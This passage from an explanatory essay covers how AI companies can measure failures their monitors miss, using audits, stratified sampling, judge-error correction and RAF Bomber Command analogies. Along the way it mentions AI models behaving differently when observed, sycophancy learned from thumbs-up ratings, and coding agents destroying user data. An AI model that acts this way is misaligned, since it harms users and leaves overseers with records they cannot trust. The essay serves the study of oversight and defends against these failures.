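| 50,000 | 30 | 67% | 58% to 75% |

One person spending two minutes on each conversation would need about four working weeks for the smallest of these audits and about ten months for the largest. But even the smallest audit rules out a recall of 10%, which the reviews of flagged cases could not do.

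Without an audit, a company may also make its monitor worse while its published figures improve. The table below shows what might happen if engineers changed the score at which the monitor flags a conversation, assuming 1,800 failures in total.

| Threshold | Flagged | Confirmed failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Original | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 67% |
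| Loose | 20,000 | 1,560 | 8% | 87% |

With the strict threshold, reviewers would confirm nine out of ten flags and might think the monitor excellent, although it would miss half the failures. The loose threshold would catch many more failures, but reviewers would have to read about 13 conversations to find each one.

Too many false alarms can make a monitor useless. Some British bombers carried MONICA, a tail radar that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came close behind. It went off so often that crews usually switched it off. To test whether MONICA saved lives, Dyson compared losses with and without it, separately for each operation and type of aircraft. This was necessary because Halifaxes usually had higher loss rates and were more likely to have MONICA, but also tended to fly the less dangerous operations. Aircraft with MONICA had slightly more losses than he would expect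 if it had no effect, but the difference was small enough to be chance. An AI company could similarly compare how much harm occurs on systems with and without a monitor, to see whether the flags lead anyone to prevent failures.

### When an audit finds no failures

A clean audit doesn't prove that the monitor missed nothing. If failures occur at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

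**upper 95% limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ number of cases reviewed**

If reviewers had found no failures in the 5,000 unflagged conversations, the failure rate could still have been as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. That would again mean about 600 missed failures, so the company could conclude only that recall was probably at least 67%. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would need to check about 22,500 unflagged conversations and find no failures.

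Random audits are therefore poor at finding very rare failures, however serious they are. If a dangerous failure occurred 20 times in the 1,000,000 conversations and the monitor missed every case, an audit of 5,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read and that the company samples from all the conversations. If the original sample had contained three more failures that the reviewers overlooked, the estimate of missed failures would double to about 1,200, and recall would fall to 50%. An audit of stored conversations also can't cover any that the company has deleted or has no right to read.

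### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

In a simple random audit, most of the reviewers' time goes to harmless conversations. Stratified sampling reduces that time by dividing conversations into groups, or strata, and reviewing a larger share of the riskier groups. Auditors can group conversations by the monitor's score, since a conversation that it almost flagged is more likely to contain a failure than one with a very low score.

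Because the sampling is uneven, a raw count of failures would distort the results. The analyst therefore gives each reviewed case an inverse-probability weight, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in 18 conversations in a group, each failure they find there counts as 18.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
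| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Almost flagged | 18,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 20 | 360 |
| All others | 980,000 | 4,000 | 245 | 1 | 245 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **7,000** | | **1,221** | **1,805** |

Failures make up 17% of the reviewed conversations but, after weighting, only 0.18% of all conversations. Reviewers again read 5,000 unflagged conversations, but this time they find 21 failures instead of 3, which gives engineers many more examples to study. The standard error of the estimated number of missed failures falls by only about a quarter, because the estimate still depends heavily on the one failure found in the largest group. One more failure in that group would have raised the estimated total by 245.

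Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method to measure how often its users see images and videos that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has drawn a new sample every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on how many times people viewed it and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models:

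**chance of selection ∝ views × (risk score + a small constant)**

The constant gives every item that people viewed some chance of selection. Without it, items with a risk score of zero could never be sampled, and the audit would miss the safety models' mistakes about them, as a review of only flagged cases would.

In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 draws, the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they relied on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few cases then carried enormous weights.

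In the simulation, as the risk score became outdated and got worse at separating violations from harmless items, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A bad score therefore wastes reviewers' time but doesn't bias the estimate. By contrast, a count of flagged cases changes whenever the monitor changes.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that, in theory, the best sampling scheme would select only the failures. Using that scheme would require already knowing which cases are failures. The paper recommends dividing the cases into strata and sampling unevenly within each one, so that the strata give some protection if the scores are misleading.

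### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When people can't read the flagged conversations, perhaps because there are too many or because they are private, the company has only the classifier's count. It can correct that count if it knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, which it can work out from the classifier's sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged).

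Flags come from real failures that the classifier catches and from harmless cases that it flags by mistake:

**share flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on small differences in the classifier's specificity. For example, a classifier might flag 0.2% of conversations and have a sensitivity of 80%.

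| Specificity | Estimated failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.250% | 2,500 |
| 99.95% | 0.188% | 1,880 |
| 99.9% | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.7% | Below zero | Impossible |

With a specificity of 99.8%, mistakes on harmless conversations would account for all the flags. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 70% would raise the estimate in the third row only from 0.125% to 0.143%.

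Telling a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.8% takes a lot of human labelling. In 1,000 harmless conversations, a monitor would raise about one false alarm at 99.9% and about two at 99.8%. Even if reviewers checked 20,000 harmless conversations and found 20 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.17%.

False alarms are also the main concern at Pinterest, according to Dobi and colleagues. The company normally reports the uncorrected figure internally, but corrects it with the Rogan–Gladen formula once the false-alarm rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. When violations are rare, labelling mistakes usually raise the measured rate, so staff are suspicious of sudden rises. Before accepting a rise as real, they relabel the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts.

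A company is better off having reviewers read flagged conversations if they can. In the example with 2,000 flags, reviewers had already removed the 800 false alarms, so the estimate didn't depend on knowing the specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point. If there are too many flags to read, reviewers can read a random sample of them instead.

### Using language models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use language models as reviewers. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. A language model that labels or grades material is often called a judge, and its mistakes need the same correction as any other classifier's.

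Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would give a score of 60% to a model that answers half of the questions correctly, and 84% to a model that answers 90% correctly. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at 75%, so the judge overrates models below that accuracy and underrates models above it.

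Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and add a confidence interval. The interval has to reflect uncertainty about the judge as well as about the model, so they estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a group of cases that people have also labelled. With *n* cases that only the judge has labelled, and a calibration set of *m*₀ harmless cases and *m*₁ failures, the variance of the estimated rate θ is approximately:

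**[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²**

Here *p* is the share the judge flags, *q*₀ is its specificity and *q*₁ is its sensitivity. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the sample of traffic, from the specificity and from the sensitivity.

When failures are rare, θ² is almost zero, so uncertainty about the sensitivity adds little to the variance. Suppose the earlier classifier, with a specificity of 99.9%, scans a million conversations, and people label 20,000 harmless cases and 200 failures to calibrate it. About 94% of the variance then comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so more human labels should go to harmless conversations. To choose the split, Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten cases of each kind, then calculating where further labels would narrow the interval most.

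The number of labels needed also depends on how rare the failure is. In one example, about 200 labelled cases were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That precision may be adequate for exam scores, but it is too coarse for measuring a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations.

### When one calibration is reused

Human labels are expensive, so a company may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later model. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the answer.

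He measures a judge's quality by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this score, so a score of 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In the biology test, a comparison that used the same calibration for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The estimators did relatively well on mathematics questions, where the judges' scores were higher and more similar for the two models.

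A monitor can produce a false trend in the same way. Suppose a company calibrates its classifier on an old model and finds a sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99.9%. It then releases a safer model whose style sets off more false alarms.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.125% | 0.100% |
| Specificity of the classifier | 99.9% | 99.85% |
| Share flagged | 0.20% | 0.23% |
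| Estimate using the old calibration | 0.125% | 0.163% |

The failure rate has fallen by a fifth, but the corrected estimate has risen by 30%. The error comes entirely from the outdated specificity, not from the Rogan–Gladen formula.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate that people find in a labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's results on the sample differ from its results on the rest of the traffic. In Fiedler's simulations, an improved version of this method stayed reliable as the judge's accuracy on the two models diverged, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate with a shared calibration eventually did worse than no correction. However, prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample from every model.

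Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the mix of conversations in the labelled sample differs from that in the traffic. Fiedler's objection is about a different assumption. A company can satisfy both assumptions by having people label a fresh random sample of the current model's conversations, but this gives up the saving from reuse.

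A judge may also be less accurate on some topics than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates separate error rates for different groups of prompts and responses. Similarly, Pinterest draws the items that people check by the same method as its main sample, because a test set of convenient, clear-cut examples would miss the difficult cases on which its labelling model makes more mistakes.

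Human labels are also imperfect, as the disagreements between OpenAI's clinicians showed. People would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations than about the difficult ones the clinicians graded. But if experts disagree about what counts as a failure, a company can't establish that its judge has a specificity of 99.9% until it defines failure more clearly.

### How developers measure their own traffic

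Developers have published several estimates of how common certain behaviour is across all their users, including those who never complained. One of the largest studies, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million interactions on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 60% used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study used an automated pipeline designed to protect users' privacy.

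They found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. Severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality was rarer. They estimate that it would occur in about 76,000 conversations a day, or roughly one in 1,300, for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

With a sample this large, chance could plausibly change the second estimate by only about 6% in either direction, but labelling mistakes could change it far more. If the pipeline wrongly gave this label to one in 2,000 of the other conversations, about two-thirds of the apparent cases would be false. Wrongly flagging the same share of other users would account for a third of OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

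Privacy protection makes these mistakes harder to measure, because people have to read some conversations to find out how often a company's pipeline is wrong. The company could ask randomly chosen users for permission, but those with something painful or embarrassing to hide might refuse more often, which would introduce a new selection effect.

These rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Software development and other technical work made up about 40% of the Claude.ai interactions but carried minimal risk of disempowerment, the study's term for weakening users' control over their beliefs, values or decisions. If this work carried no risk at all, the rate of severe reality distortion potential in the remaining conversations would be about 0.127%. If technical work then grew to 60% of interactions, the overall rate would fall by a third, from 0.076% to 0.051%, even if Claude's behavior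 didn't change. Analysts comparing two periods should therefore compare each type of use separately.

The study covers one week of consumer use, so its rates may not hold for business use or for other times of year. It has a great advantage over a collection of complaints, because a conversation could count as harmful even if the user was happy with it.

### User ratings

Ratings depend on users both deciding to rate an answer and recognising whether it was good. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so thumbs-down ratings have good precision. As with a monitor, good precision doesn't show how many bad answers the ratings miss.

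User feedback is especially likely to miss sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become too sycophantic. It had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal it used to train the model. A few days after the update, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

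OpenAI also uses ratings to test new models before release. It gives the model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattering people, a test based on approval will tend to show an improvement. Similarly, the bomber crews of 1941 would have seemed accurate if Bomber Command had relied on their own reports of whether they had hit the target.

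The invented example below shows how ratings can move in the wrong direction. Users rate 3% of flattering answers, and 95% of those ratings are positive. They rate 1% of other answers, and 80% of those ratings are positive. An update then doubles the number of flattering answers.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Other answers | 90,000 | 80,000 |
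| Thumbs up | 1,005 | 1,210 |
| Thumbs down | 195 | 190 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 84% | 86% |

The failure has become twice as common, but approval has gone up and complaints have gone down. Reading every rated answer would also give the wrong rate. Before the update, 25% of rated answers (300 of 1,200) were flattering, compared with 10% of all answers. Reviewers who read 1,000 answers drawn at random would find about 100 flattering ones before the update and about 200 after it, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

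Asking randomly chosen users for a rating would remove only the first filter. People with strong feelings would no longer dominate the results, but users who enjoyed the flattery would still approve of it, so someone else has to judge the answer. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI has staff try out new models informally before release, which it calls "vibe checks". These checks can catch problems that ratings hide, but an informal trial by a few people can't show how often a problem occurs among millions of users.

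*Who's in Charge?* also found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably, so a company that trained a model to earn more thumbs-up could make this kind of harm more common.

Pinterest also found that, across its policy areas, the share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that people may not report harmful content they were looking for. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory might not report the answer if it does.

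Ratings can still help a company decide which conversations to review. It could divide answers into three strata (thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated), draw a random sample from each and weight the results. Reviewers would quickly find many ordinary failures in the thumbs-down sample. The other two samples would show how many failures users had liked or ignored. The company could then work out for which failure modes a change in ratings reflects a change in how often the failure occurs.

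## Finding failure modes that nobody reports

A random audit can find a failure only if the failure left a record. Some failures destroy their records, and others leave records that look normal. If every failure of a certain kind does one or the other, analysts may never learn that the failure mode exists. British bomber crews faced this problem from 1943, when German night fighters began shooting at them from directly below.

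### The guns that crews never saw

The Germans called the weapon Schräge Musik ("slanted music"), their term for jazz. According to Kaiserslautern American's *Eine kleine Nacht Jazz Musik*, German testers began experimenting in 1942 with pairs of cannon fixed to fire steeply upwards, and pilots first used them on a large scale on 17 August 1943. Pilots flew underneath a bomber, aimed at a fuel tank in its wing and broke away.

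Dyson explains that the fighter pilot could see the bomber outlined against the night sky, while the bomber's crew could not see the fighter. Few crews survived to describe the attack. The fighter's guns also fired no tracer (ammunition that glows in flight), so crews in other bombers saw an explosion with no apparent cause.

British designers had already had the same idea. According to an online discussion, *Schräge Musik*, the Air Ministry once asked for a fighter with an upward-firing gun, and two designs went through trials in 1931. Analysts could therefore have listed upward fire as a possible cause before any crew reported it.

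### When Bomber Command found out

Dyson gave conflicting accounts of what his section knew about the guns. In 2006 he wrote that it did not know they existed and learned about them too late to respond. In *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, an interview recorded in 1998, he placed the discovery after the war and blamed the section for missing "an obvious idea". But in his 1979 book *Disturbing the Universe*, quoted in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, he recalled that the section already had a theory called "Upward-Firing Guns", and that it proved correct.

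Bomber Command's monthly reports, as quoted second-hand, also suggest that somebody knew about the attacks from below. The January 1944 report draws attention to four attacks from almost vertically below. One fighter stayed under a Lancaster's rear turret, where the gunner couldn't aim at it. The July 1944 report describes 20-millimetre cannon mounted at 70 degrees and tentatively estimates that 10% or 20% of fighters carried them.

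The January original is hard to find. The online collection *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command*, from Kelly's History, lists the section's report on July 1944 losses as number 109 but marks the January report as missing. The quotations may also come from a separate series on enemy tactics. Another place to look is the section's own 1945 history, which has chapters on night tactics and bomber losses and is available through the Laurier Military History Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command*.

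If the quotations are accurate, Dyson was wrong to say that the section didn't know. He worked in the statistical subsection, while colleagues elsewhere collected crew reports and studied damaged aircraft, so he may not have seen what they wrote. But the January passage describes the fighters' position without identifying a new kind of gun. The first clear description dates from July 1944, about 11 months after the guns' first large-scale use. Either way, the Command lost bombers for many months to a weapon that its crews' reports had not clearly revealed.

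Once the Command knew what to look for, it reportedly re-examined records of damage to bombers that had returned. These suggested that the Germans first used the guns in January 1944, about five months after the date given above, and that the guns accounted for about 10% of the fighter attacks that bombers survived. Their share of the losses could have been much larger. For example, if bombers survived half of all ordinary fighter attacks but only a tenth of attacks by upward-firing guns, then among 100 damaged bombers that returned, the 90 hit in ordinary attacks would imply 90 losses. The 10 hit by upward-firing guns would imply another 90, so the guns would have caused half the losses.

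### Investigating failures with no known cause

Bomber Command knew that it couldn't explain many of its losses even before anyone described the guns. *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* lists 2,072 unexplained losses between July 1942 and May 1945. If a failure mode leaves no witnesses, its victims will probably end up among the unexplained cases. But a large number of unexplained cases doesn't prove that an unknown failure mode exists, because known ones may also leave too little evidence to identify them.

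Failures may also be recorded in the wrong category. *Operational Research in the R.A.F.*, an official history, records that aircrew and ground staff often misdiagnosed damage. A crew hit by a fighter it never saw could easily have blamed flak. From February 1943 Bomber Command appointed trained engineers to help inspect damaged aircraft, because too many report forms were incomplete, especially for the worst-damaged bombers.

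Flak often damaged a bomber without destroying it, so close inspection of returning aircraft could reveal a new weapon. In March 1943 a rectangular shell fragment with cuts along one face lodged in a bomber over Essen. Analysts collected similar fragments over the following weeks and suggested that the Germans were now controlling how their shells broke up. Experts took some months to accept this.

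The analysts needed evidence from outside their own records to study aircraft that didn't return. They had long mapped each raid's route and the losses that other crews observed. In early 1944 they added the movements of German fighter units, which they knew from intercepted radio messages. According to the RAF history, they would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if they had done this earlier.

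An AI company can follow the same procedure. It should keep "cause unknown" as a separate category, since a reviewer or language model that has to choose a known cause will file new kinds of failure under old ones. It can then check whether the unexplained failures cluster. Suppose a coding agent has 400 failed runs, 100 of them on one operating system. If 80 of the 400 have no known cause and 50 of those 80 are on that system, half of its failures are unexplained, compared with 10% elsewhere. Engineers should start with those 50 failures and compare them with other records, such as software updates and server faults.

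In August and September 2025, Anthropic had to work out why users were complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints didn't point to a single cause, and the company's own tests didn't show the decline. By its account, engineers eventually traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. This was easier than finding a failure mode that nobody reports, because users had at least noticed the symptoms.

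### Testing a safeguard on comparable cases

Another way to discover a hidden failure mode is to check whether a safeguard still reduces harm. If it doesn't, the harm may come from something the safeguard can't detect or prevent. Dyson's comparison of bombers with and without MONICA, the tail warning radar, shows how to make this check fairly.

Within each group of aircraft of the same type on the same operation, he calculated how many losses to expect among those with MONICA if it made no difference:

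**expected losses with MONICA = total losses in the group × aircraft with MONICA ÷ all aircraft in the group**

He subtracted this from the actual number and added up the differences across the groups. He also calculated how much each difference would vary by chance. The standard formula for this variance is:

**variance = (lost × not lost × with MONICA × without MONICA) ÷ (all aircraft² × (all aircraft − 1))**

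The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Aircraft | With MONICA | Lost | Lost with MONICA | Expected | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifaxes, raid A | 100 | 80 | 10 | 9 | 8.0 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| Lancasters, raid A | 200 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lancasters, raid B | 150 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **450** | **150** | **28** | **12** | **11.6** | **+0.4** | **4.2** |

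If we ignore the groups, MONICA looks harmful, because 8.0% of the aircraft that carried it were lost, compared with 5.3% of those that didn't. Within the groups, aircraft with MONICA had only 0.4 more losses than expected. The standard deviation is about 2, so this difference could easily be chance. Dyson's real data gave the same kind of result, and he concluded that MONICA was "statistically worthless".

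A difference close to zero is informative only if there are enough data. In the invented example, the 95% range runs from MONICA cutting the odds of a loss by more than half to MONICA nearly tripling them. Dyson combined many operations, so his result was probably more precise, but his essay doesn't give the numbers.

The test also compared aircraft that carried MONICA with those that didn't, whether or not the crew had it switched on. Crews usually switched it off, so the test might have missed a benefit to the few who used it.

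The test also could not detect a harm that MONICA caused to the whole group. A German fighter that followed MONICA's radar signal into the bomber stream could also have attacked bombers without MONICA. Losses would then have risen on both sides of the comparison, leaving little difference between them. This may explain why Dyson seems to contradict the aviation writer Bill Gunston, whom Aircrew Remembered, a website about wartime airmen, cites as claiming that by mid-1944 MONICA had been responsible for more bomber losses than any other single device.

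### When experience stopped helping

Dyson used the same test to check whether experienced crews were more likely to survive. Bomber Command told crews that they were, which was important for morale when only about a quarter of them completed a tour of 30 operations. He found that experience did not reduce losses. In his 1979 book, he adds that experienced crews had been safer in 1942 but no longer were by 1944.

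Experience helps a crew only if there is something they can do, such as spotting a fighter early and turning away. Looking back, Dyson thought the result showed that most losses came from an attack that even expert crews couldn't escape or defend themselves against. The Command never accepted the finding, and Dyson blames himself for not taking it seriously enough. The test alone could suggest that the main danger was one that crews couldn't see or avoid, but it couldn't identify the weapon.

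The evidence that experience had once helped may also have been weaker than it seemed. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, the section studied pilots who had gone missing. Those with fewer than three preparatory trips had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight, so the Command gave Halifax pilots more preparation. But the study left out pilots who were still flying. If squadrons had recently cut back on preparatory trips, the less prepared pilots would all have been recent arrivals, and any who had already gone missing could have flown only a few operations.

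If the earlier evidence all had this flaw, some of the change between 1942 and 1944 might have come from Dyson's better method. To find out, an analyst would have to apply the same test to both years.

Another comparison does suggest that inexperience still mattered in 1943. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of an official history, reproduces a chart of squadron losses on German targets from May to September 1943. All but one of the squadrons in No. 6 Group, the newest and least experienced group, had higher losses than the overall average. The chart allowed for differences in aircraft type, but not experience alone set the group's crews apart. On an October raid, for example, they had more difficulty staying on course because they lacked some of the radar equipment that other groups carried. Dyson's comparison of crews on the same operation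 isolated the effect of experience better, though it could still mislead if experienced crews flew in a more dangerous part of the bomber stream.

An AI company could use the same test on experienced users, who often act as a safeguard by reading an agent's commands before approving them. Suppose experienced users start half of a coding agent's runs in each group of similar tasks, and the agent destroys data 90 times a year. If experience made no difference, about 45 of those cases would involve experienced users, give or take about 5 by chance.

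| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Data losses, experienced users | 30 | 44 |
| Data losses, other users | 60 | 46 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| Experienced users, compared with the 45 expected | −15 | −1 |

The total hasn't changed, but experience no longer seems to protect users. Perhaps the agent now deletes files through a script, so the command that the user approves looks harmless. Engineers should look closely at this year's losses among experienced users, because those users would probably have stopped an obvious mistake.

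In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A company testing such a safeguard would therefore need to compare conversations of similar length. The closest published example of such a comparison is the study that adjusted the crash rates of partly automated cars for freeway driving.

### Learning from the few who returned

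About 1% of the men who were shot down made their way back to Britain. Smeed interviewed one or two of these "evaders" each week, and Dyson sometimes went with him. Most said they had no warning and never saw a fighter. They described a sudden burst of cannon fire and the aircraft falling apart around them.

Many of the men had seen nothing, which suggested that the attacks came from where crews couldn't look. If visible fighters had shot down most of the bombers, more of the men should have been able to describe one. The interviewers thought the men had little to tell them, and Dyson later regretted missing this clue.

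A few interviews can be enough to discover a common failure mode. If a hidden weapon causes half of all losses, and the interviewees are typical in this respect, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four interviewees was a victim of it. If it causes a tenth of losses, 22 interviews are needed for a 90% chance of including a victim. Smeed would have spoken to that many men within months, so the small number of evaders was probably not the main obstacle to discovering the weapon.

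Evaders were not typical of everyone shot down, since they had to get out of the aircraft first. Mike O'Loughlin, who shared an office with Dyson, noticed that the chance of escaping depended on the type of bomber. According to the 1979 book, about half the men escaped from American bombers shot down in daylight, a quarter from Halifaxes and Stirlings, and only 15% from Lancasters. Daylight might explain the higher American rate, but not the difference between Halifaxes and Lancasters, which both flew at night.

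O'Loughlin concluded that the cause was the escape hatch, which was 24 inches wide on a Halifax but 22 on a Lancaster. He spent two years persuading the Command to enlarge it. The RAF history gives similar figures for missing men who became prisoners of war: 11% for Lancasters, 17% for Stirlings and 29% for Halifaxes. It also suggests other explanations, including the Lancaster's cramped interior, its poor rear hatch and a possible tendency to break up in the air. The comparison showed that Lancaster crews were less likely to get out, but not how much of the difference was due to the narrower hatch.

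The men who could have complained about the hatch had died because of it, so O'Loughlin had to find the problem by comparing survival rates. An AI company could similarly compare how often users recover files deleted by different agents. If the rate is low for one agent, the company might discover that the agent's deletions bypass the recycle bin, even if no user has worked this out.

### Searching where AI records end

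The closest AI equivalents to a missing bomber are cases where the record suddenly stops. The company may still know that a run started or an account existed, and people outside it may know what happened next.

| Where the record ends | What to examine | Documented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent run sends back no log | The machine, its backups and the last command received | An agent's deletion of a user's home directory, though in that case a log survived |
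| A user abandons a task | The last few steps, compared with those of similar finished tasks | No clear public example of a new failure mode found this way |
| A user closes an account | The last conversations, compared with those of users who stayed | No clear public example |
| A harmed person or their family goes to court | Complaints, exhibits and chat records | The death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI |
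| A harmed person sees a doctor | Case reports and interviews with clinicians | A man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT |

Most runs, tasks and accounts end for harmless reasons, so an analyst needs a comparison group. Suppose a company runs 10,000 data-cleaning jobs and 10,000 writing jobs on similar machines, and the logs go missing for 120 data-cleaning jobs and 20 writing jobs. If network faults affect both kinds of job equally, they explain only about 20 of the 120 missing data-cleaning logs. The company could then restore a random sample of those 120 machines from backups to see what the agent did.

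The same approach works for closed accounts. Reviewers might read the last conversations of 200 people who closed their accounts and 200 similar people who didn't, without knowing which were which. If 24 of the first group had lost data, compared with 4 of the second, data loss would be worth investigating as a reason for leaving. Reviewers would need the users' permission, and the company would need to have kept the conversations. If the people who lost the most data are the least willing to let anyone read their conversations, the comparison will understate the problem.

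Court cases can reveal what happened after a user's logs end. In those logs, a user who dies may look the same as one who loses interest. The case of a boy who used Character.AI became widely known because his mother sued, which connected his conversations with his death.

Doctors may see harms that their patients don't connect with AI. In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. A monitor that looked only for distress might have missed this case, and so might a search of user complaints. The doctors couldn't see the original conversation, so they couldn't confirm what advice he had received.

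### Estimating how many reports will show something new

An analyst who has read hundreds of reports may want to know whether reading more is likely to reveal new failure modes. A method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the war gives a simple estimate:

**chance that the next report shows a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ number of reports**

If 200 reports contain 30 types of failure that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. We can see why by removing one report at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type would be new only if it appeared in none of the other 199 reports, which is true of 30 of the 200.

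If another 12 types appeared exactly twice, the 95% range for this estimate would be about 8% to 22%. The Chao formula in the earlier example of 40 failure modes estimated how many types remained undiscovered. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next report will show one of them, which is more useful for deciding whether to keep reading. If 400 reports contained only 10 types seen once, that chance would be 2.5%, and an analyst might do better to look elsewhere.

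Duplicates can make the estimate too low. If a database recorded 10 of the 30 one-off failures twice, it would have 210 reports and only 20 types seen once, so the estimate would drop from 15% to 9.5%. The estimate also depends on how analysts define a type. If they treated deleting a folder and deleting a database as separate types, they would probably have more types that appeared only once.

The formula also assumes that the next report will come from the same source, under the same conditions, as the earlier ones. It can't reveal failure modes that the source is unable to capture. In the invented example below, users can see most failures, but one failure mode almost never leaves evidence.

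| | Visible failure modes | Hidden failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected reports per year | 200 | 0.5 |
| Share of all failures | 29% | 71% |
| Share of all reports | 99.75% | 0.25% |

The hidden failure mode causes most of the failures, but an analyst would expect to wait two years for one report of it. If its capture probability were zero, no report would ever arrive, and the Good–Turing estimate would be the same whether it caused 5,000 failures a year or none.

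Reports from returning bomber crews had this weakness. If every type of attack in those reports had appeared many times, the formula would have suggested that almost no new types remained to be found, even while upward-firing guns were destroying bombers whose crews couldn't report them. A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being observed, so even a large collection of monitored conversations could miss some of its failures.

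A better check is to compare sources that miss different cases. Suppose 40 reports from doctors describe 10 types of failure, and 6 of those types never appear in the 200 user reports. The company would then know that the user reports had missed at least 6 types, whatever their Good–Turing estimate. It could search its logs for each of the 6, starting with conversations that users had rated highly or not rated.

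## Changing reporting and monitoring so that less is lost

The methods described so far use existing records, but companies and regulators can also change which failures get recorded. A change helps only if it addresses a stage at which failures are being lost. For example, a new reporting channel can't capture failures that nobody has noticed.

| Remedy | Stage it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
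| Routine random audits | Detection | Reviewers' time; strangers read private conversations |
| Retained agent logs | Attribution and recording | Storage; more private data to protect |
| Confidential channels | Disclosure | The public can't check individual reports |
| Near-miss reports | Disclosure and scope | Many more reports to read |
| Shared definitions | Capture and scope | Old and new counts no longer match |
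| Access for outside reviewers | Any stage the company controls | Security checks and staff time |
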